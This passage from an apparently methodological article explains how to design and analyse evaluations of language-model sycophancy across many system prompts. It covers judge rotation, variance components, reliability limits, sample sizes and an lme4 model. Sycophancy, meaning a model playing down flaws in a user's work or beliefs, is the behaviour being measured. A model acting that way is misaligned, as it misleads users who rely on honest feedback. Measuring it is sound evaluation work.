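The small share for wording doesn't measure the effect of system prompts or personas. Messing reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning and left the answers under test unchanged. A language model wrote the variants, which may have made them unusually similar, so he calls his estimate a lower bound. The study of twelve judge instructions described earlier found that rephrasing alone caused most of the variation in its results, so a tester can't safely assume that wording has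 little effect.

MMLU uses an answer key instead of judges, and most of the uncertainty comes from differences among questions, so adding new questions reduced the error most. Once Messing's simulated tests had used all 200 available questions, more repeats under one wording no longer helped, but more wordings still reduced the error somewhat.

### Assigning answers to judges

A tester with several judges has to decide which of them scores which answers. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, compare three ways to spend the same number of judge calls on a question:

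- Every judge scores the same answer.
- A randomly chosen judge scores each new answer.
- The judges take turns, so that each scores the same number of answers.

Let *K* be the number of judges and *B* the number of judge calls per question, a multiple of *K*. Let *g* be the variance among the model's answers to a question, *j* the variance in the judges' leniency and *r* the residual variance. The error variance for each question is then:

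every judge: (*Kg* + *r*)/*B*

random judge: (*g* + *j* + *r*)/*B*

taking turns: (*g* + *r*)/*B*

If all *K* judges score each answer, their differences in leniency cancel out, but *B* scores cover only *B*/*K* answers. Assigning one judge at random to each answer covers *B* answers but may use a lenient judge more often than a strict one. Having the judges take turns avoids both problems, so it is never worse than the other two designs. For Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks, the estimates for five judges give 2.8/*B*, 2.7/*B* and 1.8/*B* for the three designs, in that order.

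Five models answered the questions and also judged the answers. The researchers drew repeated samples with five judge calls per question and checked how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice. This happened in 51% of the samples with a single judge, 33% with randomly chosen judges, 27% when every judge scored each answer and 20% when the judges took turns.

The comparison counts only judge calls. Taking turns over five answers requires generating all five, whereas five judges can all score a single answer, so the advantage of taking turns shrinks or disappears if generating an answer costs more than judging one. Taking turns also cancels only each judge's average leniency, not the interactions between judge and question or any bias that all the judges share.

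Each judge should score the same number of answers from every system prompt. Otherwise a lenient judge could make one prompt look less sycophantic than the rest. Rotating the judges, with one judge per answer, works well for estimating averages and rankings. It is less suitable for splitting variance, because when two repeats get different scores, the analyst can't tell whether the answers differ or the judges do.

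### When more questions stop helping

A judge may also be lenient toward the style that one particular system prompt produces. Suppose a company wants to rank its system prompts. Asking more questions reduces the error from the interaction between system prompt and question, but the interaction between system prompt and judge, σ²(sj), is the same however many questions there are. With unlimited questions, the relative coefficient approaches:

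σ²(s) / (σ²(s) + σ²(sj)/*k*)

If σ²(s) is 0.5 and σ²(sj) is 0.2, one judge can never give a coefficient above 0.71. Three judges raise the limit to 0.88.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this limit for benchmarks that use language models as judges. The study compared 42 systems, each pairing one of 14 models with one of three prompt configurations. Nine judges scored each answer three times, from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, the limit for one judge was 0.60. With 30 questions, reaching 0.8, a common standard for reliability, would take 25 judges.

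These figures depend heavily on which judges are used. Anand deliberately included a weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. With only the six current models as judges, the limit on MT-Bench rose to 0.798 and the number of judges needed fell to five. On his other three sets of questions, the limit for one current judge was between 0.83 and 0.93, so a single judge could be enough.

The scoring method mattered as much as the number of judges. When Anand replaced his general instructions with MT-Bench's instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the limit rose from 0.62 to 0.80 in a matched comparison. The number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 fell from 18 to three. In a smaller test where judges chose the better of two answers, the limit was 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so a tester using this method needs to run every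 comparison in both orders.

The number of questions needed for extra precision rises steeply near the limit. With MT-Bench's own scoring method, one judge needs 77 questions to reach a coefficient of 0.75, while two judges need 30. At 0.80, no number of questions is enough for one judge. Anand's best design for MT-Bench was 30 questions and four judges with 120 judgments, and 108 questions and ten judges with 1,080. For ranking systems, one score per judge was best at every total number of judgments he examined. But a tester who wants to separate the interaction between system prompt and question from chance needs repeated answers.

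Anand's MT-Bench data also give a rough estimate for prompts. Differences between systems made up only 4.5% of the variance in single scores, and 56% of that came from differences between prompt configurations of the same model. The prompt configurations therefore accounted for about 2.5% of the variance in single scores.

### How many system prompts?

Each system prompt provides only one observation of how much prompts vary. Asking more questions makes that observation more precise but doesn't add another. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the variance among system prompts, as a multiple of the estimated variance. Like the earlier interval for four personas, it assumes that the prompts' averages follow a bell curve and are known exactly, so real intervals will be wider.

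| System prompts | Confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 times |
| 20 | 0.58 to 2.1 times |
| 40 | 0.67 to 1.6 times |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.3 times |

A study with four or five system prompts can easily miss the ones that matter. If 10% of products use a system prompt that makes the model unusually sycophantic, a random sample of five will contain none of them 59% of the time, compared with 1.5% for a sample of 40.

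A pilot study helps with some of these decisions. In one of Messing's tests, a pilot with 30 items and three wordings was enough to identify the largest components in a study with five times as many items. The pilot's prediction of the full study's error variance was within 6% for one scoring method and 26% too low for the other. He took the pilot data from the full study, so a new pilot would probably do somewhat worse. He also simulated using one model's components to plan a study of another. The predicted error variance was off by 55% to 154%, but the recommended improvement was wrong only 9–13% of the time.

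A pilot with five system prompts estimates the variance among prompts too imprecisely to determine how many prompts the full study needs. For the same number of answers, using more prompts and fewer questions estimates that variance more precisely. With the components used above, 600 answers from 30 prompts, 10 questions and two repeats would estimate the system-prompt component of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.16. With five prompts, 60 questions and two repeats, the standard error would be 0.37.

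Bayesian priors can prevent absurd estimates, such as a variance of exactly zero, but they can't make up for testing too few system prompts. Suppose an analyst's prior guess for the system-prompt variance is 0.1, weighted as heavily as data from five prompts. If five tested prompts give an estimate of 0.5, the combined estimate is about 0.3. If 40 prompts give the same 0.5, the combined estimate is about 0.46. An analyst with few prompts should therefore show the result under several priors. A prior from earlier research is useful only if that research sampled similar system prompts, and most published studies used personas chosen to be very different from one another.

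Resampling has a similar limit. The two-way bootstrap described earlier draws new sets of system prompts and questions from the ones tested. Five prompts allow only 126 different sets, and because some prompts repeat within a set, the variance within a set is on average 20% smaller than among the original five. No set can include a kind of prompt that the tester never tried. Resampling only the questions is worse, because it ignores every other source of uncertainty. Anand found that this made the margin of error 1.3 to 2.8 times too small for comparisons between systems scored by one judge.

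### A complete study of sycophancy

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a model's sycophancy depends on the products that use it. A reasonable design asks 50 questions under each of 40 system prompts, twice each, for a total of 4,000 answers. The table compares this design's expected standard errors with those of a study that also collects 4,000 answers but uses five system prompts and 400 questions.

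| Component | Assumed size | 40 prompts, 50 questions | 5 prompts, 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Question | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sampling | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The developer draws the 40 system prompts at random from the products that the result should cover. In each of the 50 questions, a user shares a piece of work or a belief with a known flaw and asks what the model thinks. The developer chooses the questions before seeing any answers and doesn't favor those that best separate the system prompts. Anand chose questions that separated systems well, and the variance between systems was about ten times as large as on MT-Bench. Such questions are efficient for ranking, but they would exaggerate how much system prompts matter in ordinary use.

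Crossing can create pairs that would rarely occur, such as a recipe assistant asked to review a contract. The developer can avoid this by using questions that could come up in any of the products. If the products are too different for that, the developer can divide them into groups and run a crossed study in each.

**Repeats.** Every answer comes from a new conversation at the temperature the products use. The developer sends the requests in random order, so that changes in the service over time don't coincide with a change of system prompt. The developer should also check that the repeated answers are newly generated. In Anand's study, the service that passed on his requests initially returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeated judgments, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. Separating the effect of a question's wording from that of the question itself would require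 a second wording of each question, and twice as many answers.

**Judges.** Three judge models from different developers score every answer from 0 to 10 for how far it plays down the flaw. They see the user's message, a description of the flaw and the answer, but not the system prompt. None of them should be the model under test. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first place on MT-Bench when it was the judge, although the full panel ranked it last. One judge model run through two providers counts as one judge, because Anand found that such copies disagreed only 1.4–5.0% as much as different models did.

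People should also score about 300 answers, spread evenly over the system prompts. Their scores are the only check on errors that all three judges share. For example, if all three mistake a warm tone for flattery, system prompts that ask for warmth will look more sycophantic than they are, and the system-prompt component will be too large. Agreement among the judges can't reveal this error. In Anand's analysis of ratings of article summaries, going from ten articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised the reliability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with expert ratings only from 0.60 to 0.71.

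**Analysis.** In lme4, the formula is:

`score ~ judge + (1 | system_prompt) + (1 | question) + (1 | system_prompt:question) + (1 | answer) + (1 | system_prompt:judge) + (1 | question:judge)`

Here `answer` is a separate label for each of the 4,000 answers. Because three judges score each answer, the model can separate variation among repeats, which goes into the `answer` component, from disagreement among judges about a particular answer, which goes into the residual. The judges are a fixed facet because three are too few to estimate how much judges vary in general. If the judges gave yes-or-no labels, the analyst would use a logistic model, and rare behavior would require more repeats.

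**Intervals.** The analyst computes 95% intervals with a parametric bootstrap, which means simulating 1,000 data sets from the fitted model, refitting the model to each, and taking the middle 95% of the estimates for every component and share. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 80–90% of the time when a facet had about three levels, and the parametric bootstrap raised this to about 95%. The method assumes that the effects follow a bell curve, so a two-way bootstrap, which doesn't assume this, is a useful check.

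**Reporting.** The developer publishes each variance component and its share of the total, with intervals for both. If another team used more varied questions, the system prompt's share would fall even if its component stayed at 0.5. Taking the square root of that component also shows that system prompts typically move average sycophancy by about 0.7 points on the 10-point scale.

Readers can also put the variance components into the D-study formula to plan their own tests, which they can't do with shares alone. To do so, they need to know the scale, the temperature, the judges and how the developer chose the system prompts and questions. The developer should also publish the individual scores, since averages for each cell hide the variation among repeats.
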